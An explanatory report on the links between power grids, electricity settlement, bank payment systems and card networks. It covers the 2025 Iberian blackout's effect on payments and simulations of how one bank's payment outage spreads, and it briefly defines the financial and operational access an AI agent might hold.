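# How payment systems and power grids depend on each other, and what an AI agent could exploit

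## How power grids, electricity markets, bank settlement and card networks work

Most other services depend on power grids and payment systems, which also depend on each other. Card terminals, bank data centres and the telephone networks between them run on electricity. Electricity companies use banks to pay for fuel and power, and they must put up money or bank guarantees before they can trade. Infrastructure researchers call such links dependencies, or interdependencies when they run both ways. An AI system with permission to trade power, move money or change a network's software would act where the two systems meet.

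The power grid, the market where companies buy and sell electricity, the systems banks use to pay one another, and the card networks run at very different speeds. A grid has to match supply and demand within seconds, and a card approval takes about as long. Banks settle most payments within a day, while electricity companies may pay for power a month after using it. These differences strongly affect how far and how fast a failure in one system can spread to another.

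### One megawatt-hour, from contract to payment

Britain trades electricity in half-hour units, 48 a day, under rules that Elexon's *The Electricity Trading Arrangements A Beginner’s Guide* sets out. Elexon is the company that works out who owes what in the British wholesale market. A supplier, the company that bills households, might need one megawatt-hour (a thousand kilowatt-hours) for the half hour from 18:00 on a Tuesday. It may have bought that power years earlier in a private contract with a generator. Such contracts usually cover the baseload, the minimum that customers draw at all times. Nearer the date, when the weather is easier to predict, the supplier adjusts its purchases on a power exchange, where buyers and sellers trade anonymously. Banks and other traders that own no power stations and serve no households also take part, buying power in the hope of selling it at a higher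 price.

Exchanges usually run two short-term markets. In the day-ahead market, companies submit bids and offers by a deadline the day before delivery, and a single calculation sets a price for each period of the delivery day. In the intraday market, they trade with one another until shortly before delivery to adjust for changes such as a power station breakdown or a new wind forecast. The EU's day-ahead markets share one algorithm, which matches buyers with sellers and simultaneously allocates the scarce capacity of the lines between countries. For power delivered since 1 October 2025, that algorithm has set a price for each quarter-hour, according to NEMO Committee's *15-Minute MTU in SDAC Was Implemented* (2025), a notice from the European power exchanges' joint body.

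Under the British rules, gate closure comes one hour before delivery, at 17:00 for the Tuesday half hour. By then companies must have told the grid operator how much they plan to produce or consume. The grid operator, which keeps supply and demand on the high-voltage network in balance second by second, compares these plans with its own forecast. Companies may still change their contracts until 18:00, but from gate closure they must stick to their physical plans unless the grid operator instructs them otherwise.

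Instructions to power stations and batteries on how much to produce are called dispatch. In Britain, generators submit prices in advance for producing more or less, and suppliers with flexible customers submit prices for cutting demand. The grid operator chooses among these offers, considering cost, the physical limits of the network and the time a plant needs to change its output.

The grid operator has to be this exact because imbalances change the frequency of the alternating current, which is 50 cycles a second (50 hertz) in continental Europe. Frequency falls when consumption exceeds generation and rises when generation exceeds consumption. *System frequency*, by Germany's energy regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, describes how grid operators keep it steady with three kinds of reserve, made up of power stations, batteries and other equipment that stand ready to change their output. A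 deviation of 0.02 hertz activates the first reserve, which contains the drift within 30 seconds. The second, also automatic, replaces it within five minutes and pushes the frequency back towards 50 hertz. Operators activate the third by hand after 15 minutes, partly to relieve the second. The Austrian grid operator APG points out that an automatic reserve that ran for too long would leave nothing to meet the next disturbance. Deviations of more than 0.2 hertz trigger protective equipment that disconnects plants and networks, and a fall below 47.5 hertz means an outage.

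No payment takes place anywhere in that sequence. The reserves respond to frequency, and the grid operator chooses among prices that it already holds.

Physical delivery also has little to do with who signed a contract with whom. Electricity flows to wherever demand draws it, so the generator's output does not travel to the supplier's own customers. Contracts are compared with actual output and use later, once the meter readings are in. Suppose the supplier bought one megawatt-hour and its customers used 1.1. It must then buy the missing 0.1 from the system, at a price that the rules set for such imbalances. A generator that produced less than it sold must also buy the shortfall, and a company with a surplus sells it to the system. The buyer and seller pay each other separately for the original megawatt-hour, on the terms they agreed.

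Payment for imbalances comes well after delivery. In Britain, Elexon's *Section N*, the invoicing section of the market rules, sets the first payment as close as practicable to 29 days after the delivery day. Elexon then recalculates the amounts four times over 14 months as better meter data arrive. The *Settlement Timetable Consultation on RF Reductions*, from MHHS, the programme moving British meters to half-hourly settlement, proposed shortening this period to seven months for delivery days from October 2026 and to four months from April 2027.

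Texas pays sooner, on a timetable set out in the *Commercial Operations Market Guide* (2026) from ERCOT, the grid operator for most of the state. For power bought the day before delivery, ERCOT issues a statement and an invoice on the second business day after delivery. Companies that owe money pay within two banking days, and those that are due money receive it a day later. For power traded in real time, the first statement comes five days after delivery, so the money arrives after about eight. Corrected statements follow after 55 and 180 days. Due dates must be working days for both the banks and ERCOT. Weekly cycles are common elsewhere. Italy's market operator, GME, collects and pays out net balances each week by urgent bank transfer, and AEMO's *Settlements and payments* describes weekly settlement in eastern Australia, where AEMO, the grid operator, stands between the buyers and the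 sellers.

Until they are paid, sellers are in effect lending to buyers, so markets require security. Elexon continuously estimates what each company might owe and requires it to lodge that sum as cover, either in cash or as a letter of credit, which is a bank's written promise to pay if the company does not. If a company defaults and its cover falls short, the other companies share the loss in proportion. The delay between delivery and payment gives the grid time, because a payment that fails today is for electricity that people used last week or last month. The delay also ties every electricity company to a bank, because the company cannot trade without cover.

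### How banks pay one another

When an electricity company pays an invoice, the seller usually has its account at a different bank, so the company's bank owes that bank the money. The final transfer between the two banks is called interbank settlement, and it normally takes place between their accounts at the central bank.

A real-time gross settlement (RTGS) system settles payments one at a time, immediately and in full. The euro area's RTGS system is T2, which the area's central banks run jointly. It carries large payments between banks, commercial payments, and the central banks' own lending operations, as Cremades, Esandi and Pérez (2025) explain in the Bank of Spain article *The Impact of the 28 April 2025 Blackout on Spain's Payment Systems*. Transfers are final, so the paying bank cannot take the money back, even if it collapses an hour later. Settling at the central bank also removes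 the risk that the institution holding the accounts will fail. However, a bank needs the whole sum at the moment of payment, so central banks lend to banks within the day, generally against securities.

Netting needs far less money. Suppose bank A owes bank B €100 million, B owes C €80 million and C owes A €90 million. Paid one by one, these debts come to €270 million. If the banks net their positions first, A and C each pay in €10 million and B receives €20 million, which settles all three debts. Until then, however, no payment is final, and if A fails, the amounts for B and C change too. Systems that handle many small payments therefore net several times a day to limit the sums at risk, while the largest payments go through RTGS. Spain's clearing system for ordinary transfers runs six cycles a day. The first three settle the same day and the others the next.

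The two methods are linked because netting systems generally settle their final balances at the central bank. In *The interdependencies of payment and settlement systems* (2008), the Committee on Payment and Settlement Systems, a body of central banks, found that many other systems within a country depend critically on its main large-value payment system. The electricity market also uses such systems. A power future is a contract that fixes the price of electricity for a later period. A clearing house, which stands between buyer and seller and guarantees that each trade gets paid, collects the losses on these contracts every day. In Spain, those daily payments run through the central bank's part of the euro RTGS system, and a member without an account there must appoint a payment agent that has one, according to BME Clearing's *Electricity Daily and Expiry Settlement*. A margin call, which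 is a clearing house's demand for more money as security, therefore links the power market directly to the RTGS system.

### A card purchase, online and offline

When a customer in Madrid buys €40 of groceries by card, the payment involves an issuer, the bank that gave the customer the card, and an acquirer, the firm that accepts card payments for the shop. A card network such as Visa or Mastercard connects the two and sets the rules they follow.

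The first step is authorisation, the issuer's approval of the purchase. This usually happens online. The terminal sends a request through the acquirer to the issuer, which confirms that the customer is genuine, checks the balance, assesses the risk of fraud and sends back an answer. If the issuer approves, the shop can hand over the groceries, although no money has moved yet. Clearing comes next, when the parties exchange records of the day's purchases and work out how much each bank owes. Settlement, the actual payment between the banks, follows on the next day in Spain. Some debit networks, particularly in the United States, combine authorisation and clearing in a single message. Either way, the shop, like the generator, delivers first and is paid later, relying on the issuer's approval in the meantime.

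That approval normally requires a working connection to the issuer, but offline authorisation does not. The chip in a modern card is a small computer built to the EMV standard (named after Europay, Mastercard and Visa), and the issuer can load it with limits within which it may approve purchases alone. *Offline payments*, from Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, describes the sequence. The customer inserts the card and enters the PIN, the chip approves the purchase if the amount is within its limits, and the terminal stores the record. When the connection returns, the terminal sends the stored records to the acquirer, the issuer debits the customer, and the shop gets its money. The terminal needs no data connection during the purchase, but it still needs electricity from the mains or a battery.

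The floor limit is the largest single purchase that a shop may accept offline at the issuer's risk. A separate limit on the card caps the customer's total offline spending and resets the next time the issuer approves a purchase online. Sweden has recently raised both. In the Riksbank's *Increased possibilities to make offline card payments in Sweden* (2025), banks, card networks and retailers agreed to aim for a floor limit of at least 2,000 kronor (about €200) and a card limit that would cover a household's food, medicine and fuel for a week. Terminals must try to connect online first, and contactless payment does not work offline. The scheme has applied since 1 July 2026 to interruptions of up to seven days, and it covers most adults with cards from the participating banks. In Spain, Cremades and colleagues found that offline use was limited and mostly confined to some large retailers.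 Cash machines there work online only.

EMV Connection's *Merchant Processing During Communications Disruptions* (2016) describes two other options for shops when a customer's card cannot approve a purchase offline. It covers the United States, where many cards, including those using the common debit application, lacked the offline function. With deferred authorisation, the shop completes the sale, stores the card details and asks the issuer for approval once the connection returns. If the issuer refuses, the shop may have to bear the loss. With a forced posting, the shop sends the purchase straight to settlement without asking for approval, and it may lose the money if the purchase is later disputed. Both options let the shop keep selling but move risk from the bank to the shop, whereas a true offline approval within the floor limit leaves the risk with the issuer. If the shop's connection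 works but the issuer's computers do not, the card network answers on the issuer's behalf, which is called stand-in processing.

### Four kinds of dependence

Most later work on linked infrastructures starts from four categories that Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly defined in *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies* (2001). The definitions, which Penn State World Campus reprints, fit power and payments well enough.

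One system physically depends on another when it needs the other's material output. For example, a bank's data centre needs electricity. Power grids don't depend on payment systems in this way, because payments are not a physical input to generating electricity.

In a cyber dependence, one system relies on information from another. ERCOT, which runs the Texas power market, feeds data on each completed payment into the system that calculates how much credit every trader has left, so it needs accurate information from banks to determine who may keep trading.

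Geographic dependence comes from shared location. The three engineers give the example of a power line and a fibre-optic cable slung under the same bridge. If the cable carries card requests, a collapse of the bridge would interrupt both electricity and payments, even though neither depends on the other.

One system depends logically on another when the other's state affects it through a mechanism that is not physical, cyber or geographic, most often through human decisions. For example, a bank that withdraws an electricity supplier's letter of credit leaves the supplier without cover for its trades, even though every power station and cable still works. In *Incorporating Logical Dependencies and Interdependencies into Infrastructure Analyses*, Petit and Lewis (2016) attribute this fourth kind of dependence to human decisions and actions at the management level. They write that analysts have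 treated it as a catch-all for "human factors" and have rarely included it in their assessments. This omission matters because most of electricity companies' dependence on banks is logical.

| Who | Needs what | From whom | Kind of dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shops, banks, card processors, telecoms companies | Electricity | Power grid | Physical |
| Shops using online authorisation | A connection to the card issuer | Telecoms companies and card networks | Cyber |
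| Grid operator | Measurements from the network and a channel for dispatch | Telecoms companies | Cyber |
| Electricity market operator | Data on which traders have paid | Banks | Cyber |
| Electricity suppliers and generators | Cash or letters of credit as cover | Banks | Logical |
| Clearing house for power futures | Members' daily payments | RTGS system | Logical |

### Cascades and common causes

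In a cascading failure, a failure in one system causes a failure in another, which may then make the first one worse. In a common-cause failure, both systems fail because something they both rely on fails or because the same event, such as a storm, hits them both. Stergiopoulos, Kotzanikolaou and colleagues (2015), in *Time-based critical infrastructure dependency analysis for large-scale and cross-sectoral failures*, add a third type, the escalating failure, in which trouble in one system worsens trouble that began independently in another, for instance by slowing repairs.

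The distinction affects which protections work. If a power cut has stopped a shop's card terminal, restoring the power will generally bring the terminal back, so backup electricity protects against this kind of cascade. If a flood has ruined both a substation and a bank's data centre, repairing the substation will not restore the data centre, and a generator in its basement may be under water too, so the protection is to put sites far apart. The central banks' committee made a similar distinction for payment systems. A bank that runs short of money in one system may fail to deliver in the next, so the disruption spreads in sequence, whereas an outage at SWIFT, the messaging service that banks in many countries share, would reach many systems at once.

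"Cascade" also has a narrower meaning. Grid engineers use it for a chain of failures inside a single grid. The definition from Alberta's grid operator that CIPedia's *Cascading Failure* quotes, for example, refers to the uncontrolled successive loss of system elements. A blackout can be a cascade in that sense and still leave payments largely intact. Stergiopoulos and colleagues cite data from media reports showing that failures that cross from one infrastructure to another are more frequent than researchers had expected, but seldom reach infrastructures four or five steps down the chain. Most began in energy or in telecoms and computing. Press reports probably miss less noticeable failures, including those that backup equipment stopped at the first step, so the figures describe noticeable failures better than failures overall.

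### AI agents and two kinds of access

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps, with limited human review of each step. What it could disrupt depends first on what its owner allows it to access.

Financial access is permission to trade, move money or commit credit on someone's behalf. On the Tuesday described above, an agent with financial access might bid in the day-ahead market, correct the supplier's position during the afternoon, lodge cover with Elexon or pay an invoice. Electricity companies have long delegated some of this work. Under the British rules, a notification agent, usually one of the two firms in a contract or the exchange itself, reports contract volumes for both firms. Each firm must authorise the agent beforehand, can set a time limit on the authorisation or withdraw it at any time, and remains responsible for the figures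 the agent submits. Software with financial access raises the same questions about limits, withdrawal and liability, but it acts faster.

Operational access is the permission or ability to change the software, networks or equipment that run a service. At a bank or card processor, it includes access to office and server systems. At a power company, it may extend to operational technology, the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as switches and turbines. The definition includes ability because a program can have more access than anyone intended, for example through an error in its permissions.

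A company can let a program trade without giving it access to a control room, or let it install server updates without giving it a bank account. Trades, payments and promises of credit affect other firms mainly through the decisions those firms make in response, so financial access mostly involves logical dependence. Changes to software or equipment act directly on physical and cyber links, and their effects can arrive within seconds, whereas a missed electricity payment may go unnoticed for days.

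## What happens to payments when the power fails

In a power cut, card processors switch to their own backup power, but many small shops have none. The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 cut mains power to shops, telecoms networks, processors and banks at once, so it is unusually good evidence of which steps in a payment stop first.

The Iberian blackout began at 12:33 Spanish time, when the peninsula's grid separated from the rest of the European network and collapsed. More than 50 million people lost power, according to the European Central Bank article *Keep calm and carry cash* (Faella and Zamora-Pérez, 2025). Half the peninsula had electricity again by late evening, but some areas had none for about 22 hours.

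### What the Banco de España measured

Cremades and colleagues at Spain's central bank, the Banco de España, used minute-by-minute transaction counts from Redsys, one of Spain's main card processors, the companies that pass payment messages between shops and banks. They compared Monday 28 April with Monday 7 April to avoid Easter week, when people shop differently. Payments on the two mornings followed almost the same pattern until the power failed. The study has no regional breakdown and no data from electricity or telecoms companies, so the economists could not match the fall in payments in a particular town with the hours when that town had no power or phone signal.

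Card payments fell by 55% on the day of the blackout and cash withdrawals by 34%. Payments through Bizum, a Spanish service for sending money by phone, fell by 75%. Between noon and midnight, people spent €340 million by card, compared with €757 million on 7 April.

### Where the chain broke

The table below follows a payment from the shop to the central bank. Most of the backup times come from Cremades and colleagues. The telecoms times are Chile's legal minimums, taken from *Zero Energy Day* (Gonzales, Ito and Reguant, 2026), a study of the country's blackout of 25 February 2025.

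| Link | What it does without mains power | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Shop | Tills, scales and computers stop, unless the shop has a generator | As long as the fuel lasts |
| Card terminal | Runs on its battery | About 24 hours in average use, 72 on standby |
| Mobile base station | Runs on backup power | At least 4 hours under Chilean rules |
| Core telecoms site | Runs on backup power | At least 48 hours under Chilean rules |
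| Cash machine | Most use a small battery to shut down safely | Usually 10 to 20 minutes; up to 96 hours at some sites with generators |
| Card processor | Switches to its own power supply | Ran through the Iberian blackout |
| Bank head office | Switches to its own power supply | Kept the main banks' phone apps running through the blackout |
| Euro RTGS system, T2 | Uses computers in Italy and Germany, which kept their power | No interruption |

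A payment terminal in average use runs for about a day on its battery, longer than the outage lasted almost anywhere on the peninsula, so batteries were not the main limit on payments. Many shops could not trade without a till, invoicing software or scales, even if their terminals were charged. Some shops closed because nobody knew how long the outage would last, and customers put off purchases for the same reason. At the worst moments, payments at small shops were more than 80% below those of 7 April.

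Large retailers lost hardly any payments in the early afternoon. The Banco de España surveyed a sample of retailers and found that the larger ones tended to have generators, while small local shops without them had to close. Some large chains also had connections from more than one telecoms company, or terminals that could issue and record an invoice without the shop's main computer. If the connection failed, some used offline authorisation. A few took on customers from shops that had closed. Large retailers fell behind in the late afternoon, but Cremades and colleagues think that weaker demand, and perhaps reduced supply, probably explain this better than trouble with payment equipment.

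On the day of the blackout, card spending from noon onwards fell by 35% at large stores and food companies, 46% at petrol stations, 62% in restaurants and 73% on the railways. Large stores and food companies took 43% of card spending in those hours, up from the usual 30%.

Telecom failures kept payments down even after the power came back. In many areas, phone and data connections returned up to two hours later than the electricity, so a shop could reopen but still be unable to take most cards because it couldn't reach the issuers. Chile's rules help explain why mobile networks fail during a long outage. They require only four hours of backup at base stations, and the Chilean blackout lasted from 3:16 p.m. until around midnight for most customers.

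Online shopping fell during the blackout because customers lost their connections and many retailers' servers lost power. CaixaBank Research, part of a large Spanish bank, estimated in *The economic impact of the blackout in detail* that online card spending fell by 54% across Spain. Online spending also fell on the islands, which had kept their electricity, probably because the servers were on the mainland.

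The main banks' phone apps kept working throughout because head offices had backup power, but many customers could not connect to them. Bizum payments fell further than card payments because Bizum requires both the payer and the payee to have a connected phone or computer, and it has no equivalent of the chip that can approve a card purchase offline.

Spain's clearing system for transfers also stayed in service, with some delays. Instant transfers were hit hardest, at first because customers could not get online. Late in the afternoon, communications failed at both the main and the alternative providers, which delayed the recovery of the system that clears instant transfers. Cremades and colleagues nevertheless describe the clearing system as operating normally, which is fair for its computers and power supply but overstates how well its connections worked.

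### A failure of payments or of shopping?

Cremades and colleagues conclude that most of the fall in retail payments came from sales that could not take place, not from payments that failed. But in *How do we pay when the power goes out?*, a blog post from the same central bank's cash department, González Constán (2026) wrote that electronic payments "simply stopped working". That is too sweeping, because people spent €340 million by card after noon, even if some of them were in places that had kept their power or already had it back.

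Closed shops do not explain the whole loss either. In *On the Resilience of Payment Methods*, Alvarez, Argente and Van Patten surveyed consumers in the United States, Spain and Sweden, and nearly half were unable to use their preferred electronic payment method during outages. The economists also combined American spending records with data on power cuts, and found that spending fell less where people had more access to cash. Cash would have made no difference if the shops had simply been closed. How much of Spain's loss came from closed shops and how much from failed payments remains unknown. Gonzales and colleagues make the same point about Chile, where their data do not distinguish a failed payment from a customer who never came.

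### Cash machines

A cash machine has much less backup than a card terminal. Its battery is usually there only to let it shut down without damage. Fewer than 4% of Spanish machines have an alternative source of power, and even those need a network connection. Some machines that kept working ran out of banknotes, according to González Constán.

Withdrawals fell by only about a third on the day, even though few machines had backup power, partly because the blackout began after midday and people in some areas could withdraw money again that evening. Those who found a working machine also took out more. In Portugal, the number of withdrawals fell by 34% but their value fell by only 24%, as the average rose from €78 to €90, according to central bank figures in *Portugal* (2026), a report from the Portuguese news agency Lusa. Portuguese withdrawals increased between 1 and 2 p.m., while some machines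 still had battery or generator power.

Demand for cash also rose in places that never lost power. Faella and Zamora-Pérez examined about 4,500 Spanish cash machines and found withdrawals well above normal on the Balearic and Canary Islands and in Ceuta and Melilla, Spain's two cities in North Africa. They attribute this mainly to caution, although some people may have been preparing for a trip to the mainland. On the mainland, many people probably used cash they already had, since 39% of Spaniards kept some at home as a precaution.

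### How well the measurements agree

Other estimates of the fall in card payments are lower than the Banco de España's 55%. CaixaBank Research used payments with CaixaBank cards, and BBVA Research's *The blackout in real time* (2025) did the same for customers of BBVA, another large Spanish bank. Chile provides a comparison from outside Europe.

| Source | What it measured | Fall on the day | Compared with |
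|---|---|---|---|
| Cremades and colleagues | Card payments processed by Redsys, Spain | 55% | Monday 7 April 2025 |
| CaixaBank Research | In-person card spending, mainland Spain | 42% | Mondays in March and April 2025, and regions that kept their power |
| BBVA Research | Card spending by customers in affected provinces | 41 percentage points | Non-holiday Mondays in April 2024 |
| Lusa, from Banco de Portugal data | Purchases at terminals, Portugal | 36% | Average of the previous two weeks |
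| Gonzales and colleagues | Card transactions by value, Chile | 33% | The day before, adjusted using the same weeks in earlier years |

The gap between the first two rows is smaller than it looks. The Banco de España's spending totals, which also show a 55% fall, start at noon, while CaixaBank counted the whole day, including a normal morning. If a quarter of a typical Monday's card spending happens before noon, a 55% fall after noon is a fall of about 41% over the whole day.

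The choice of comparison affects the figures too. CaixaBank's method is the most careful because it removes nationwide changes that would have happened anyway, such as those caused by the weather or the calendar. It needs regions that kept their power. Spain had some, but the Portuguese data allow no such comparison. Portugal's figure also uses a two-week average that includes part of Easter week, a period that Cremades and colleagues deliberately avoided. The most detailed Portuguese result is for restaurants and catering, where the number of card purchases fell by 60% and their value by 80%.

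### The rebound

Much of the lost spending returned within two days. Cremades and colleagues compared 29 and 30 April with the same days a week earlier. Card payments were 9% higher on 29 April and 33% higher on 30 April. Bizum payments were 78% and 132% higher, and cash withdrawals were 114% and 105% higher.

CaixaBank estimated that total household spending fell by 34% on 28 April. It estimated that extra purchases over the next two days made up for more than half of the loss, reducing it to 15% of a normal Monday's spending. In-person card spending recovered more fully than online spending, where the net loss was still 28%. In Chile, people made up for nearly half of the loss within four days. Gonzales and colleagues found that sales recovered strongly at shops whose customers could wait, such as sellers of durable goods, but that losses were more lasting for perishable goods and for services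 tied to a particular time.

During the Spanish rebound, card payments were further above normal on 30 April than on 29 April, whereas a simple catch-up would normally fade. BBVA Research found the same pattern, with increases of 14% on 29 April and 37% on 30 April. The public holiday on 1 May probably explains part of the second day's increase, because people tend to shop more on the eve of a holiday. The holiday is less likely to distort CaixaBank's estimate, because customers on the islands had it too.

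Cash withdrawals rebounded by far more than they had fallen. After allowing for the holiday, Faella and Zamora-Pérez found that withdrawals on the mainland were about 40% higher than a return to normal behaviour would have produced. Some people were replacing what they had spent, and others seem to have decided to keep more cash at home. Banks and cash transport companies refilled the machines on 29 and 30 April with 15% more cash from the Banco de España than on the same days of 2024.

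### Why interbank settlement ran normally

While small shops were losing most of their payments, banks were settling with one another almost as normal. T2, the euro RTGS system, recorded no incidents, nor did its sister systems for securities and instant payments. Iberclear, which settles trades in Spanish securities, asked for a later cut-off time as a precaution. BME Clearing, the clearing house that collects daily payments on Spanish electricity futures, also operated without incident while most of the country had no electricity.

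One reason is that large payments between banks need far fewer sites to stay open. Each one involves two head offices, the central bank and the connections between them, and the head offices had backup power. Card purchases need hundreds of thousands of locations to have everything a shop requires to trade, plus a working connection to the card issuer. The rules also differ. European Central Bank regulation requires operators of important payment systems to plan for continuity, and Spanish law requires processors to manage their technology risks, but shopkeepers can choose whether to buy a generator.

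Whether a payment can wait also matters. A company that cannot send a transfer at 2 p.m. can usually send it that evening or the next morning, but a passenger who cannot buy a train ticket does not travel. The total number of ordinary transfers in Spain did not fall significantly, but 33% of them settled on the same day, compared with a monthly average of 20%. Only the clearing system's early cycles settle on the same day, so the higher share suggests that people and companies sent fewer transfers than usual after the power failed. CaixaBank also found no significant effect on household spending by transfer or direct debit.

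T2 performed well, but its computers are in Italy and Germany, where the power stayed on. The blackout showed that Spanish banks could reach a working settlement system from buildings with backup power, but it did not test how such a system copes with a blackout of its own. Redsys and the Spanish clearing system provide better evidence because they were inside the affected area. Both ran on alternative power, which is reassuring for an outage of several hours. Cremades and colleagues describe the processors' backup as suited to short episodes of this kind, but do not say how many hours it would last.

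### Longer and repeated outages

Some power cuts last far longer than the Iberian one. On 9 February 2026, twelve days after Storm Kristin, about 48,000 Portuguese customers in the area it hit still had no electricity, according to ECO News' *About 56,000 customers still without power due to storms* (2026). A card terminal's battery would have run out long before then, and a shop with a generator would have needed repeated fuel deliveries.

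Among countries with repeated outages, Ukraine has the best national card statistics. Russia began large-scale attacks on Ukraine's power system in October 2022. From May to December of that year, the number of transactions with Ukrainian cards was 1.4% higher than in the same months of 2021, according to Ukrainian News' *Number of transactions with payment cards up 1.4% to 5.6 billion* (2023). But millions of Ukrainians had left the country, and the share of cashless shop payments made abroad rose from 6.3% to 19.1%, so card use inside Ukraine may well have fallen. The eight months also include the summer, before the main attacks on the grid.

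The figures for 2025 are more informative. Odessa Journal (2026), citing central bank data, reported that card transactions rose by 10% from 2024 and that about 92% of them took place inside Ukraine, almost the same share as the year before. Attacks on the power system continued throughout the year. Annual totals cannot show how many purchases failed on a particular evening, and people may have shopped at other hours, much as Spaniards shopped later in the week. Even so, years of interrupted supply did not drive Ukrainians away from cards, and 95.5% of card transactions in 2025 were cashless payments rather than withdrawals.

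Preparation probably explains much of the difference from Spain, where shops and customers had no warning. The National Bank of Ukraine organised a network of bank branches that can operate during a blackout, where customers of one bank can withdraw money from another's machines. The network grew from just over 1,000 branches to more than 2,370, in about 390 cities and towns, according to an interview with the central bank published by NoCash. The branches have alternative power, backup communications, extra staff and better arrangements for transporting cash. The central bank also reported, in *Banking System Remains Stable*, that its interbank payment system had kept working during the attacks. It has an incentive to reassure the public during a war, but card payments probably would not have grown as they did if the systems behind them had failed for long periods.

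Hurricanes are harder on payment systems because they destroy equipment as well as cutting off its power. Alvarez and colleagues found that outages after American hurricanes sharply reduced household spending, with electronic payments falling and cash use rising. A training course from FEMA, the US emergency management agency, describes a grocer whose generators powered the shop and its cash register after one such storm. For the first month the shop could accept only cash. Its card terminal and cash machine did not work, even with the generators running, because both needed a link to a mobile phone mast. In the second week the owner could not refuel the generator for two days, and lost more than $30,000 worth of meat and other perishable food.

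Cash also depends on electricity and roads. After Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico in September 2017, some areas ran short of banknotes even though the island had plenty, according to the Atlanta Fed (2018), the branch of the US central bank that supplied them. Armoured trucks could not get through on many roads, and many bank branches stayed closed. In mid-December, 35% of the island still had no power.

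## How a settlement or card outage spreads

Payment systems also fail while the electricity is on, usually because a component breaks or somebody makes a mistake. These outages are easier to interpret than the Iberian blackout because shops are open, tills work and customers have a phone signal, so the payment system must be the cause of any failed payment. A card processor's failure reaches shops within seconds but mostly spreads no further. When a large bank can no longer send money, the resulting shortage of money spreads from bank to bank, because banks rely on incoming payments to make their own.

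### Settling 300 with 60

A bank's liquidity is the money it has ready for payments. An RTGS system settles every payment in full, but banks need far less liquidity than they owe because a bank can pass on money minutes after receiving it. This reuse is called liquidity recycling.

Suppose banks A, B and C each start the day with 20 in their accounts at the central bank. A owes B 100, B owes C 100 and C owes A 100, in payments small enough to send 20 at a time. In each round, every bank pays 20 to the next bank in the ring and receives 20 from the one behind it, which it uses for the next round. After five rounds the banks have settled debts of 300 with the 60 they started with, and each still holds 20.

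Now suppose a fault stops B from sending payments, but its account can still receive them. The other two banks keep sending payments as long as they have money.

| | A holds | B holds | C holds | Settled so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| After round 1 | 20 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| After round 2 | 0 | 60 | 0 | 60 |

In the first round, A pays B 20 and C pays A 20. A then passes C's 20 on to B, which leaves B with all the cash and A and C with none. Only 60 of the 300 has settled. B owes 100 of the 240 still unpaid. A and C owe the other 140, even though their computers are working.

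If A realised what was happening, it could refuse to pay B and end the day with 40, but only 20 of the 300 would settle. A loan works better. If the central bank lends C 80, C can pay A in full and A can then pay B in full, so the loan releases payments of 140. Once B recovers and pays C its 100, C repays the loan and every bank has its starting balance again.

Netting also saves liquidity. In *Overvågning af den finansielle infrastruktur 2025*, the Danish central bank's annual review of the country's payment systems, Natorp, Hedemann and colleagues (2026) calculate that netting cuts the money banks need for everyday payments from 50 billion kroner a day to 11 billion, and for securities trades from 207 billion to 7 billion. These savings depend on every bank being ready to pay its share. If a Danish bank has not set aside enough, the clearing system for everyday payments removes it from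 that round, which changes what the other banks owe and may leave them with less than they expected. This happened several times in 2025, mostly just after Denmark moved its settlement to the euro area's platform. The banks had enough money overall but were still learning to manage their balances on the new system.

### A large bank that cannot send

In *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System*, Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2020) of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimated what would happen if a cyber attack put one of the five most active American banks in the position of B in the ring for a whole day. Their 2018 data included the payments between banks on Fedwire, the US central bank's RTGS system, and each bank's balance at the central bank every evening. Fedwire carried about $2.8 trillion on an average day, and five banks sent close to half of it.

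B can still receive payments when it cannot send them because a Fedwire payment takes effect when Fedwire receives the sender's request. Money therefore keeps arriving in a bank's account even if the bank cannot see it. Eisenbach and colleagues call such a bank a liquidity black hole. They compare the effect to what happened in the days after 11 September 2001, when damage to offices and communications in lower Manhattan disrupted payments between banks.

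For each of the five banks and each business day, the economists deleted that bank's outgoing payments, left all other payments unchanged, and recalculated the other banks' evening balances. They counted a bank as impaired if its balance fell more than two standard deviations below its average for the previous 30 days, well outside its normal range. On average, only 6% of banks were impaired, but these were mostly large banks and held 38% of all bank assets, excluding the failed bank's. *Cyber risk and the US financial system* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2022), the final journal version, puts the average impaired share of the network at 31%.

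The economists could not observe how much money each bank wanted or needed to hold, so they counted a bank as impaired if its balance was unusually low. Impaired here does not mean bankrupt. American banks together held around $2 trillion at the central bank in 2018, and some could have been counted as impaired with plenty left. The 31% therefore measures how far a shortage would reach, but it is a much weaker guide to how many banks would have been unable to pay.

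#### How the other banks react

The main estimate assumes that other banks keep paying everyone, including the bank that has stopped sending payments. Eisenbach and colleagues give several reasons why they might do this. Some banks may lack the means to notice the problem quickly. Others may hold so much money that they do not watch their balance closely during the day, or they may expect the authorities to step in.

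In a second version, each bank protects itself by stopping payments for the rest of the day once the gap between what it has paid out and what it has received exceeds its largest gap at any moment in 2018. The banks expecting those payments then fall short too, and some of them also stop paying. This hoarding raised the share of impaired banks by only about 1%. A bank that stops paying keeps its own balance up, as A did when it refused to pay B.

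The hoarding still stopped many payments. Banks that had not been attacked withheld payments worth, on average, about three-quarters of America's daily GDP. Including the attacked bank's own payments, the total could pass 2.5 times daily GDP. Fedwire moves more than 30 times daily GDP on an ordinary day, so the loss is smaller than these comparisons suggest. The missing payments ranged from 5% to 35% of the day's value on Fedwire.

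The main estimate assumes that the attacked bank sends no payments all day and that other banks keep paying it, which probably makes the spread look worse than it would be. The economists note that other banks would have more money left if they knew about the problem and held back their payments to that bank. But the main estimate covers only one day. If the outage continued, the average shortage across the system would grow from $122 billion on the first day to $1 trillion on the fifth.

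Kotidis and Schreft (2025), in *The Propagation of Cyberattacks through the Financial System*, found support for the basic mechanism in a real attack that forced a technology supplier to banks offline for several days. The attack made it harder for the supplier's customers to send payments. Banks with no direct connection to the attack also ran short of money and had to borrow or draw on their reserves. Emergency plans at the banks and the supplier cut the effect by more than half, and being able to send payments after hours helped prevent further spread. The New York simulation leaves out nearly all such responses, so it is best read as an estimate of what would happen if nobody intervened.

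### When the settlement system itself stops

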